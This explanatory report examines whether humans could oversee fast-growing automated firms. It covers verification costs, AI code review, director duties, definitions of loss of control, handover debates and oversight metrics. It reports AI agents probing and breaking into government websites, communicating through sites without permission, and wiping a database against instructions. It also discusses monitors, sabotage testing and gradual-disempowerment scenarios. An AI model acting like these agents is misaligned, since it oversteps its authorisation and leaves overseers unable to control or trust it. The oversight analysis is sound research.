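Changes to accounting standards are slower still. Governments agreed on a new world standard for national accounts in March 2025, and *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7* (Sanchez-Munez, 2026) gives 2029–30 as the target for countries to adopt it. Korinek and McKelvey point out that an earlier reform, which counted research and development as investment, took decades to go from proposal to practice. They suggest a separate "satellite" account for AI, which BEA could publish alongside GDP without changing the main figures.

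The next economic census will cover 2027. If BEA takes as long to produce detailed input-output tables from it as it did for 2017, the tables will come out in 2033. If an industrial explosion began in 2030, the tables would describe the economy three years before the explosion started.

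## Whether boards, auditors and markets can check machine-speed firms

Faster statistics would show overseers how much an automated firm had produced, but someone would still have to check that the work was correct, safe and what the person who ordered it wanted. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that once AI agents can do most tasks cheaply, the main limit on growth will be a shortage of people able to verify the results.

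### Cheap work and expensive checking

Their model rests on two formulas. Tasks run from the easiest to automate, at i = 0, to the hardest, at i = 1, and each task has two costs:

cost to automate = i/K

cost to verify = w · t/S

K stands for the computing power and knowledge that AI systems can draw on. The expert who checks the work earns a wage w and has experience S, and t is the time it takes to discover a mistake. Firms automate a task when AI can do it for less than a person's wage. They have the AI's work checked only if that costs less than the most they are willing to spend.

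In Catalini and colleagues' model, better computing raises K, which makes every task cheaper to automate but does not affect the cost of verifying it. If firms can afford to automate 30% of tasks and verify 40%, two doublings of K raise the first share to 100% and leave the second at 40%. They call the difference between the two shares the "measurability gap". They worry most about tasks that AI does cheaply and nobody can afford to check.

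All of the time t counts, even if the inspection takes only an hour, because whoever approves the work is responsible until it is clear whether the work was sound. A programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs, but the pump company might wait a year to learn that a seal had failed.

Some work is much easier to check than to do. AI can search for a mathematical proof or predict the shape of a protein, and people can confirm the answer without knowing how the AI found it. Catalini and colleagues contrast this with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before anyone knew it caused birth defects. Much of the pump company's work is easy to check, since a test rig can measure a pump's flow and pressure in minutes. Its new sealing compound is harder to check because, like thalidomide, it could have harmful effects that nobody knows about when it is made.

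Firms also need a reason to check AI's work. Catalini and colleagues expect them to pay for experts where failure is expensive, as in medicine, finance and defence. Using unverified AI is more profitable where the harm falls on other people and courts rarely make firms pay for it.

### Fewer trainees, and checkers that make the same mistakes

In the model, experience also has to come from somewhere. It changes over time as

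dS/dt = M + P − dS,

where M is the routine work that people still do, P is practice in simulations and d is the rate at which experience fades. If AI takes over the routine work that beginners learn from, M falls, and some years later there are fewer people who can check anything. Experts speed this up themselves, because their corrections become training data for the next AI system.

This loss of experience would be slow compared with an industrial explosion. If all routine work ended tomorrow, nobody practised, and experience faded by 10% a year, people would still have 67% of it after four years. Checking any one task would cost about one and a half times as much by then, and an economy that doubled every year would have 16 times as much to check. The loss of trainees would do more damage if automation took decades.

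Firms can also use AI to check AI, which gets cheaper as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting confidence false because the checker may share blind spots with the AI that did the work. The firm's records would still show more verification.

Most of this is theory. Catalini and colleagues assume that the cost of checking depends on human time and experience, so their model can't be used to prove it. If engineers could use sensors or simulations to learn in a day how a seal would wear over a year, checking would take less time and cost less. Catalini and colleagues allow for this and recommend investing in such tools. People who expect oversight to keep pace mostly disagree with them about how fast those tools will improve.

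There are data on some parts of the argument. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where employers used AI to replace work rather than assist with it. The study does not yet show that people have become worse at checking work. Catalini and colleagues' model does not quantify how much shared mistakes matter, but in 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of hundreds of language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for two models guessing at random on a four-choice question.

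### How fast the reviewed share could fall

Suppose people can review everything an automated industry makes today, but its output doubles every year while their capacity grows by 10% a year through hiring and better tools. After n years they can review (1.1/2)^n of the output. The table also shows the share they can review if output doubles every 2.2 years, as in Binder's calculation with ordinary saving, or if their capacity grows by 50% a year.

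| Years | Output doubles yearly, review grows 10% | Output doubles every 2.2 years, review grows 10% | Output doubles yearly, review grows 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 30% | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 17% | 52% | 42% |
| 4 | 9% | 42% | 32% |

Reviewers can detect faults by checking a random sample of a company's work. If a share p of the work is faulty, n random checks find at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to calculate how many audits a company needs. If a quarter of the work is faulty, 17 audits are enough to be 99% sure of finding a case, and if 5% is faulty, 90 are enough. Neither number depends on how much the company produces, so a team of fixed size could keep finding common faults however fast the company grew.

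Rare faults are different, because auditors would need about 4,600 checks to be 99% sure of finding a fault that affects one item in 1,000. The pump company's compound goes into every new pump, so any sample of them would include it, but an auditor would still have to think of running the pump hot and testing the air.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

Software is the best place to see whether reviewers fall behind, because AI writes so much of it and open-source projects publish their reviews. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI projects from 224 organisations, which accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 changes a quarter. The amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At that rate it doubles about every 18 months, close to the growth that people fear for factories.

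People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave every contributor equal weight. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and to 36% for AI-assisted ones. Combined with the growth in code, this suggests that reviewers wrote only about 10% to 30% more comments in total, on roughly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because it combines a median for contributors with an average across all changes.

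Review was weakest for 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk with automated tools. People reviewed about half of those changes in early 2024, but fewer than 30% at the lowest point. Among projects that were active throughout, the rate fell only to 40%.

A fall in comments does not prove carelessness, because the code may have become cleaner or other software may have caught small faults first. The researchers did not count how many faults slipped through. There is better evidence that relying on AI makes people worse at checking. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average.

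AI companies have said much the same about themselves. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. One of its employees described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that AI does. These are individual remarks rather than survey results, but the people making them have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

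Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring understanding directly through "comprehension audits". Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, study it without telling the team, and call a meeting at short notice. For up to about ninety minutes, the people responsible would have to explain, without help from AI, how the work was designed, what it does and how it fails. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. After repeated failures, the team would lose its right to release anything.

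No company has tried this. It would be expensive, because auditors would need to know the work about as well as the team does. Probably nobody at the pump company could pass, so it would have to hire engineers or stop expanding until someone understood its purchasing system.

### What directors must watch

Courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, have held since the Caremark case of 1996 that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports problems to them, and must not ignore its warnings. American law does not require directors to understand everything their company does. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Such cases are hard to win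 because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement.

An automated firm could easily produce the reports that courts look for, but it is less clear whether directors may rely on them. Delaware courts let directors rely on honest subordinates unless something arouses suspicion. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that this rule should cover algorithms too, as long as directors have good-faith reasons to trust them. Once software outperformed human specialists, the board might only have to make sure that it stayed better, perhaps just by keeping it up to date. Fagan compares this to accountants, who don't check a pocket calculator's sums by hand.

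Comparing an AI system to a calculator works for tax software, whose answers an independent expert can check. It works less well for a system that chooses suppliers, signs contracts and also writes the report on how well it did. Directors can test a calculator with sums they already know, but they can't test next year's purchasing decisions that way. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely on officers, employees and carefully chosen experts, but it is unclear whether an AI system counts as any of these.

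Governments may soon depend on boards even more. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 encourages each of them to hire an outside auditor, who would report to the company's own board and not to any public authority.

### Companies with no human manager

Delaware requires a corporation to have at least one director and every director to be a "natural person", and other states have similar rules. Some states let shareholders abolish the board if they all agree, but the shareholders then control the company themselves. If another company owns the shares, people control that company.

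Fagan sees a possible gap in the rules for limited liability companies, a more flexible type of firm. Someone could set one up, sign an agreement binding it to a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Under a uniform law that states can adopt, a company with no members dissolves after 90 days, but the founder's agreement might be able to change that. Fagan nevertheless thinks companies without human managers are probably illegal today, and that courts could often still hold the founder responsible.

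Fagan worries more about AI systems whose owner nobody can identify, since they could avoid tax and undercut businesses that pay it. One remedy would be to let whoever first takes control of such a system own it, and to pay them a bounty if it isn't worth owning.

State legislators have begun to limit the legal status and powers of AI systems. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in the Ohio House in 2025 would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager.

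But the Ohio pump company could comply with such a law by having one human director approve whatever its AI systems proposed, and that director could do the same for fifty other companies. The requirement usefully gives courts someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't ensure that person understands the business.

### The flash crash and the automatic brake

Markets have already faced decisions made faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010 a large investment firm started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these traders did about half of all the trading in the contract but kept hardly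 any of what they bought.

About 13 minutes after the selling began, an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price started to recover. Some shares kept falling for a few minutes, and a few sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The pause worked without an explanation of what had happened, which American regulators took nearly five months to publish.

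Within weeks the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause for any large company's shares that moved by 10% in five minutes. Since 2013, exchanges have instead blocked trades too far from a share's recent price, and paused trading if the price stays at the limit. But on 24 August 2015 exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold many shares, and the pauses made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

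Trading is easy to stop because a few exchanges handle it under one set of rules, and a falling price is a clear trigger that everyone can see at once. A five-second pause does no damage, and exchanges can cancel the worst trades afterwards.

Factories are harder to pause safely than trading, and no single number shows that a factory has gone wrong. Letting a glass furnace cool can ruin it, and Samsung's chip factory in Texas took more than a month to recover from a power cut in 2021. Stopping one supplier also stops its customers, who may include hospitals and water companies. A pump that is already giving off vapour in someone's building can't be cancelled the way a trade can. Halting new construction would do less damage than halting production, so it is the closer equivalent of a trading pause.

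Investors can also check a firm by refusing to fund it, but they don't always want to. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". The company still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so investors may have learned little from this one. But they almost certainly saw it, and they evidently expected the profits to outweigh the risk.

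### Agents on government websites

AI companies should be better than anyone at watching their own agents, but they have missed a good deal. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two SEC websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in new model misbehavior disclosure*). American investors rely on the SEC to check companies. The agents had reached only public information, and OpenAI found no sign that they had changed anything. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, date the activity to the summer.

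Huamani and Burke credit OpenAI's own review of past activity with the discovery, while Görgen credits Transluce, an independent research lab. Both accounts may be partly right, because Transluce says it found new details on the open web and passed them to OpenAI. Transluce also found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website.

Most of what OpenAI had reviewed by then was routine research, in which agents looked up public pages to answer questions. This may be why nobody noticed sooner, since an agent that reads a government website for a good reason looks much like one that shouldn't be there, and the company was running a great many agents.

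Other cases took longer to come out. Görgen reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health portal in June, and that the company learned of it in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, about three months after the break-in.

OpenAI also had warnings before the Hugging Face hack in July, but it missed some and failed to act on others, according to its own technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that outsiders later found agents had used more than ten other websites to communicate without permission. In a letter to the company, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that it had restricted independent auditing of these failures.

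Outside investigators seem to have done well because the agents left traces on public websites. An automated factory's mistakes would mostly stay in private records, which outsiders would need permission to search.

### AI as auditor and supervisor

AI has a longer record of auditing in finance than in any other field. In a 2022 study of accounting firms, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues found that a typical increase in AI investment was associated with a 5% lower chance that a client would later have to correct its accounts. It was also associated with about 7% fewer accounting staff after four years, as Catalini and colleagues would expect. The US Treasury says that machine learning helped it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year.

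AI can also find faults in work by other AI systems. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more of the bugs that researchers had planted than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. That model was much weaker than today's, so a current one would probably catch more bugs and report fewer false ones.

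Automated supervisors have failed badly when nobody checked them. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan accused people of cheating on unemployment benefits. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases the system had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in 93% of them. The system followed fixed rules and was far simpler than modern AI, but officials let it decide on its own because they didn't have the staff to check each case. In Anthropic's trial shop, by contrast, the AI chief executive approved most of the lenient treatment it was supposed to prevent.

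In the cases where AI helped, someone could compare its findings with a known answer, such as a forged cheque or a planted bug. The pump company's regulator would have no known answer for a compound never used in pumps, but it could create test cases with known answers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that AI companies direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether their oversight catches it. A regulator could similarly put a hundred fake hazards into test copies of a firm's purchasing records and count how many the AI auditor found. This would measure how well the auditor spots the kinds of hazard people can think of, but not other kinds.

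## When drift counts as loss of control

Regulators who can't check an automated firm's work may still be able to close the firm. Whether they have lost control depends on the definition. Researchers and lawmakers use "loss of control" for anything from a misbehaving chatbot to human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that most writing on the subject never explains what control is or what exactly people would lose.

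### What each definition requires

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by Bengio, defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, if at all. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where people could regain control at extreme cost. The 2026 definition includes those cases.

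The definition doesn't specify how people lose control. The 2025 edition described two routes, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). AI systems can evade or oppose oversight (the active route), or people can delegate important decisions to AI because of competition or trust, as firms do in the production web (the passive route). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes "passively ceding control", but its advice on assessing the risk focuses on whether AI systems can undermine control and how often they do so. Those measurements would miss passive loss of control, such as a board that no longer reads its company's contracts.

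*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) grades loss of control by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion. "Bounded" loss of control does major damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Loss of control can result from a misaligned AI system or an ordinary malfunction.

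A review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. The estimates run from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction.

This method handles slow drift badly. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for a scenario's severity and its persistence, so their graph can't show a scenario that is very hard to stop but does little damage, such as a network of automated firms that feeds everyone well and that nobody can close. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* similarly defines loss of control to include cases without power-seeking AI, but reviews the evidence only for cases with it.

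*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in an "effectively irreversible" way without any AI system seeking power. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because automated firms outbid them for land and energy. The paper treats even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, though living standards might never fall.

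The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the broadest of the four definitions, covering risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this has arguably happened already. In one case, a coding agent wiped a company's live database after its users had told it not to change anything.

The table compares what the definitions require. Intent here means that a person or an AI system is trying to take control from others.

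| Definition | Misaligned AI? | Intent? | Harm? | Permanence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No | No | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No | Not in its wording | No, but regaining control must be at least extremely costly |
| Stix and colleagues | No, a malfunction is enough | No | Yes | Only for the strict grade |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | Losing influence is itself the harm | Yes, in effect |

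### Four tests and three cases

Oversight requires people to see, judge and stop what a firm is doing. The definitions add two further considerations, which are what stopping would cost and whether the loss is permanent. Together they suggest four tests:

1. Can people see what is happening?
2. Can they judge it? The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes, fears a time when "we won't understand finance, we won't understand politics".
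3. Can they stop it at a cost they could bear?
4. Can they still change their minds later?

Being able to stop something now is different from being able to change one's mind later. A country that bought all its insulin from one automated network couldn't close the network this year, but it would still have a way out if it could build its own insulin plant within five years. Conversely, a government might be able to close a new industry easily today, but lose that option by letting the last engineers who could replace it retire.

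The pump company is hard to judge because its AI systems choose the suppliers and write the records. But its shareholders can shut it down this year or next, and its customers can buy pumps elsewhere.

Now suppose several hundred automated firms make machine parts and sell them mostly to each other. Regulators receive every filing but can't work out what the firms are doing. They could still withdraw the firms' licences. Investors would lose money and building projects would stop, but nobody would go hungry. Withdrawing the licences would become more expensive with each year of growth.

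In a third case, a network of automated firms supplies a country's food, power and medicine. Even if the network published all its records and independent experts fully understood them, the government could not shut it down without causing deaths.

| | Pump company | Machine-parts sector | Food, power and medicine network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people see it? | Partly | Partly | Perhaps |
| Can they judge it? | Poorly | No | Perhaps |
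| Can they stop it at a bearable cost? | Yes | Yes, for now | No |
| Can they change their minds later? | Yes | Yes, at a rising price | Only if they can build a replacement |
| *Loss of control under:* | | | |
| EU code of practice | Only if a model can't be reliably directed or shut down | Only if a model can't be reliably directed or shut down | Probably, if nobody dares shut the models down |
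| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No | Yes, if nobody can direct it |
| Stix and colleagues | A deviation at most, if an AI fault causes harm | Bounded, if an AI fault does great damage | Bounded, if an AI fault does great damage; strict only in a case like extinction |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | Not yet | Yes, if there is no way back |

People can keep control of an automated network that they cannot safely shut down. Nobody could switch off today's electricity grid without losing food and medicine too, yet few people would say that humanity has lost control of it. Engineers can replace a transformer, and governments can close a coal plant or dismiss a utility's managers. The test for loss of control should therefore cover partial corrections as well as shutdown. If a ministry could still get the automated network to make more insulin and less steel, the network would be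 under human control, but it would not be if the firms worked around each correction.

### When a few owners control the machines

Suppose three people own every automated firm, and the machines obey them. The *International AI Safety Report* definition of loss of control wouldn't apply, because the systems are still under someone's control, however powerless everyone else might be. Chan and colleagues also list humanity losing control over AI systems and the erosion of checks on power as separate harms.

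Keeping them separate makes sense because the remedies differ. Better alignment would help if the machines were ignoring their owners, but here it would only make the owners more secure. Everyone else would need elections, courts, taxes and competition law, which could also weaken. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the main functions of a state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation someone needs to seize power.

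We can tell which problem a country has by asking the four questions about both the owners and the public. It could have both problems, because three owners who no longer understood their own firms might control them only in name.

### Markets that nobody ever controlled

A sceptic could object that people can't lose control of an economy they never controlled. Markets have run for centuries without anyone deciding how much bread a city bakes, and few people could explain how the bread gets there.

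Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people have had influence even without control. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and by their measure about 60% of GDP goes to pay workers, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. They don't claim this always produces good results, and they mention human trafficking as a market that exists because people pay for it. But even brutal economic and political systems depended on human workers, while automated firms would not.

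Governments have also stopped parts of the market. In early 1942 the United States halted civilian car production for the rest of the war, then let it resume, without needing to control the whole economy. It is therefore useful to compare what people can do about automated firms with what they could do about earlier firms. If regulators never understood an industry, failing to understand its automated version is not a loss of control, but losing the power to close it would be.

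### Authority that people hand over knowingly

People might also give up control on purpose. In November 2026 leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether they should.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, helped start the argument with *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay of Ball's own views adapted from an October lecture at Harvard. In the lecture, Ball said that much of the industry expected AI to take over running companies and governments, less because people wanted this than because they thought it inevitable, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball rejects the idea and says its supporters would once have predicted far more unemployment than today's AI has caused. But Ball conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational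 tenets of liberalism" might have to go. The case for the production web starts by assuming that autonomous AI companies would beat human competitors.

Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their argument resembles the one for self-driving cars. Once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, they think, refusing to hand it authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills relied on unnamed sources for these views. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

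Rivals had already opposed the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future". Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

Amodei answered Mills's report the same day. He called the suggestion that he wants people to surrender their free will "absurd" and insisted that AI stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Handing government to AI was "a terrible idea", he wrote, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought limits might be needed where AI builds its own successors with too little supervision,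 or where people need time to adapt to losing jobs. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed about the slogans.

Altman and Amodei condemned the same thing in the same two words. Some critics doubt Amodei's sincerity. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks, such as his February statement that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks the company's other leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that the denial matches Amodei's earlier public statements, but argues that none of the companies has a workable way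 to avoid a handover if they build superintelligence.

People may accept a handover of control to AI without wanting it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone building AI at a large company who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity. This person called it "not my preferred outcome", but much better than everyone dying.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is hard to apply to automated firms. Running the pump company is a task that an AI system could do from start to finish. If thousands of boards handed the running of their companies to AI systems, those systems would decide most of what the economy built, even though nobody had voted to let them govern.

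None of the definitions exempts control that people give away willingly. The *Singapore Consensus* says that loss of control could come from deliberate decisions to release highly agentic AI systems. But delegation alone shouldn't count as loss of control. Legislatures let central banks set interest rates and can still take that power back by changing the law. A handover that later voters couldn't reverse would fail the fourth test even if everyone alive had voted for it, because people born later would never have had a choice.

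Who consents also matters. Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for AI companies' project of replacing people with machines. The pump company's directors can hand over decisions about their own company, but they can't consent for the people who breathe the vapour.

### Which rules apply, and when to raise the alarm

Some laws and codes already impose duties tied to the term "loss of control". The EU code requires developers to assess and reduce the risk. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. Its definition covers a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers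 intended.

These rules concern AI systems and mostly bind their developers. If the pump company's AI did what the owners wanted, the company would probably fall outside them, as would a thousand companies like it. Officials would have to rely on competition, safety and company law, none of which was written to keep a whole economy correctable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many AI systems. It concludes that managing it would depend in large part on how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

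Stix and colleagues warn that without a usable definition, officials could raise false alarms and miss real warnings. The EU wording could trigger an alarm whenever a coding agent disobeyed its user. Under Kulveit and colleagues' definition, nobody could be sure that control was lost until it was too late to act. The threshold for an alarm has to fall between these two. On the five-level scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, people can still correct course at level 3, but that ability may start to break down from level 4, according to the institute's *Q&A*.

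The right time to sound the alarm about an automated sector depends on how much the sector will grow before the government responds. Suppose a country could bear to close a network of automated firms as long as the network supplied no more than 20% of the country's medicine, and that this share doubled every year. If the government took two years to respond, the share would quadruple, so the alarm would have to sound at 5%. If the government could respond in three months, the alarm could wait until about 17%. At 5%, most people would probably see the network as a successful new industry, and the government would have to act before anything had gone wrong.

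## Which signs would show early that oversight was slipping

Three kinds of figures seem worth collecting as early warning that oversight is slipping. Growth signs measure how fast automated production is expanding. Dependence signs measure how hard it would be for people to manage without it. Oversight signs measure how quickly people notice and correct mistakes. These can change independently, so one kind can't stand in for the others.

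Signs of growth include the number of robots made, electricity use, orders for machine tools, and the share of output that firms reinvest. Machine-tool orders should rise earliest, because machinery is among the first industries to grow in Binder's model and customers order machines well before they arrive. Trade associations in Japan and the United States publish figures on these orders every month. The share reinvested is easier to misread, since China has invested more than 40% of its GDP for about two decades while its factories still employed many people.

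Signs that firms are becoming less dependent on people are harder to find. One is the share of trade between firms in which no person takes part on either side, because human customers have little influence over automated firms that sell mainly to each other. Nobody publishes this figure, since an invoice doesn't show whether a person agreed to the price. Italy's tax agency already receives an electronic copy of most invoices between businesses, so it could collect the figure by adding a box to the form.

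Another sign of dependence is a fall in the number of staff who can run a plant by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and working the switches. If those engineers had all retired by then, ordinary statistics would not have shown the loss before the attack.

Signs that oversight is slipping include people taking longer to detect faults, taking longer to stop the system responsible, and reviewing a smaller share of output. Good results on one measure can hide bad results on another. The pump company's inspector ordered a halt within a week of learning about the compound, but took a year to learn about it. In 2012, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital soon saw that faulty software was flooding the stock market with orders, but they took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the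 firm lost more than $400 million. The share of output reviewed is the weakest of these signs on its own, because reviewers can cover the same share while reading it less carefully.

### The gap between oversight needed and oversight achieved

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics for companies that automate AI research, several of which would also suit a factory. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. A company that doubles its reviewers while its agents make four times as many decisions has more oversight but probably a wider gap. The paper also distinguishes what a company could check from what it does check, since managers with plenty of skilled reviewers may still skip reviews to save money.

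Some of the metrics measure only one side of the gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it gets. A list of what AI systems may do without approval indicates how much it needs, and records of how researchers spend their hours show how much it gets. The metric that comes closest to measuring the gap itself uses a random sample of AI's work, such as code changes or analyses of experiments. The company records whether a person reviewed each piece, which defects were found, how serious they were and how long people took to find them. More defects would suggest a wider gap.

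This metric is also one of the hardest to collect. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and a company that stopped looking would find fewer defects and appear to improve. Fast growth would also distort the time to discovery. If a company's output has always doubled yearly, half of everything it ever made is less than a year old, and nobody has had time to find the defects that take longer to show up. The average discovery time would look short no matter how poor the checking was. Analysts could avoid this by comparing work of the same age, for instance by counting the defects found within six months of each release.

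### What AI companies publish

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Claude did none of the measured research entirely by itself in August but at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

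IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August. One monitoring system checks actions before they happen and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. Another reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, and people read the 50 or so most serious, about one in 2,000. That share is useful to follow over time because it would probably halve if the agents' work doubled and people still read 50 a week.

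These figures are signs of oversight, but they don't measure how far it falls short. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. Anthropic could find out which by planting known bad actions and publishing the share that the monitor caught, as Chan and colleagues recommend. None of the figures shows how long a bad action went unnoticed. OpenAI's November figures on research tasks measure what its agents can finish, which is closer to a sign of growth than of oversight.

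### What public trackers cover

The most relevant public tracker is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which follows 12 signs that AI might be driving explosive growth. For each sign, the researchers use data up to 2019 to estimate how far it would normally move from its 2010 level. A reading at or above the 80th percentile of that range counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence.

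Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note on a tracker and two related dashboards, reports that on 1 July 2026 six of the tracker's indicators showed no evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. In May, seven had shown none. The two strong readings were for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets. Both shares have been rising for a long time, and because the tracker compares them with 2010, the continuation of an old trend counts as evidence. The lab concludes that there is no decisive evidence of a transformation.

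Two of the 12 indicators come close to being signs of dependence. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital instead of workers, across its whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making the product and everything that went into it without paid human work. The figure for electronics has been flat or slightly falling. These indicators can't show whether people could take over if the machines stopped.

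The lab's payroll dashboard shows that since November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Fewer beginners now could mean fewer people able to take the work back from AI later. But the sample includes only firms that stayed in it for five years, so it would miss newly founded automated firms.

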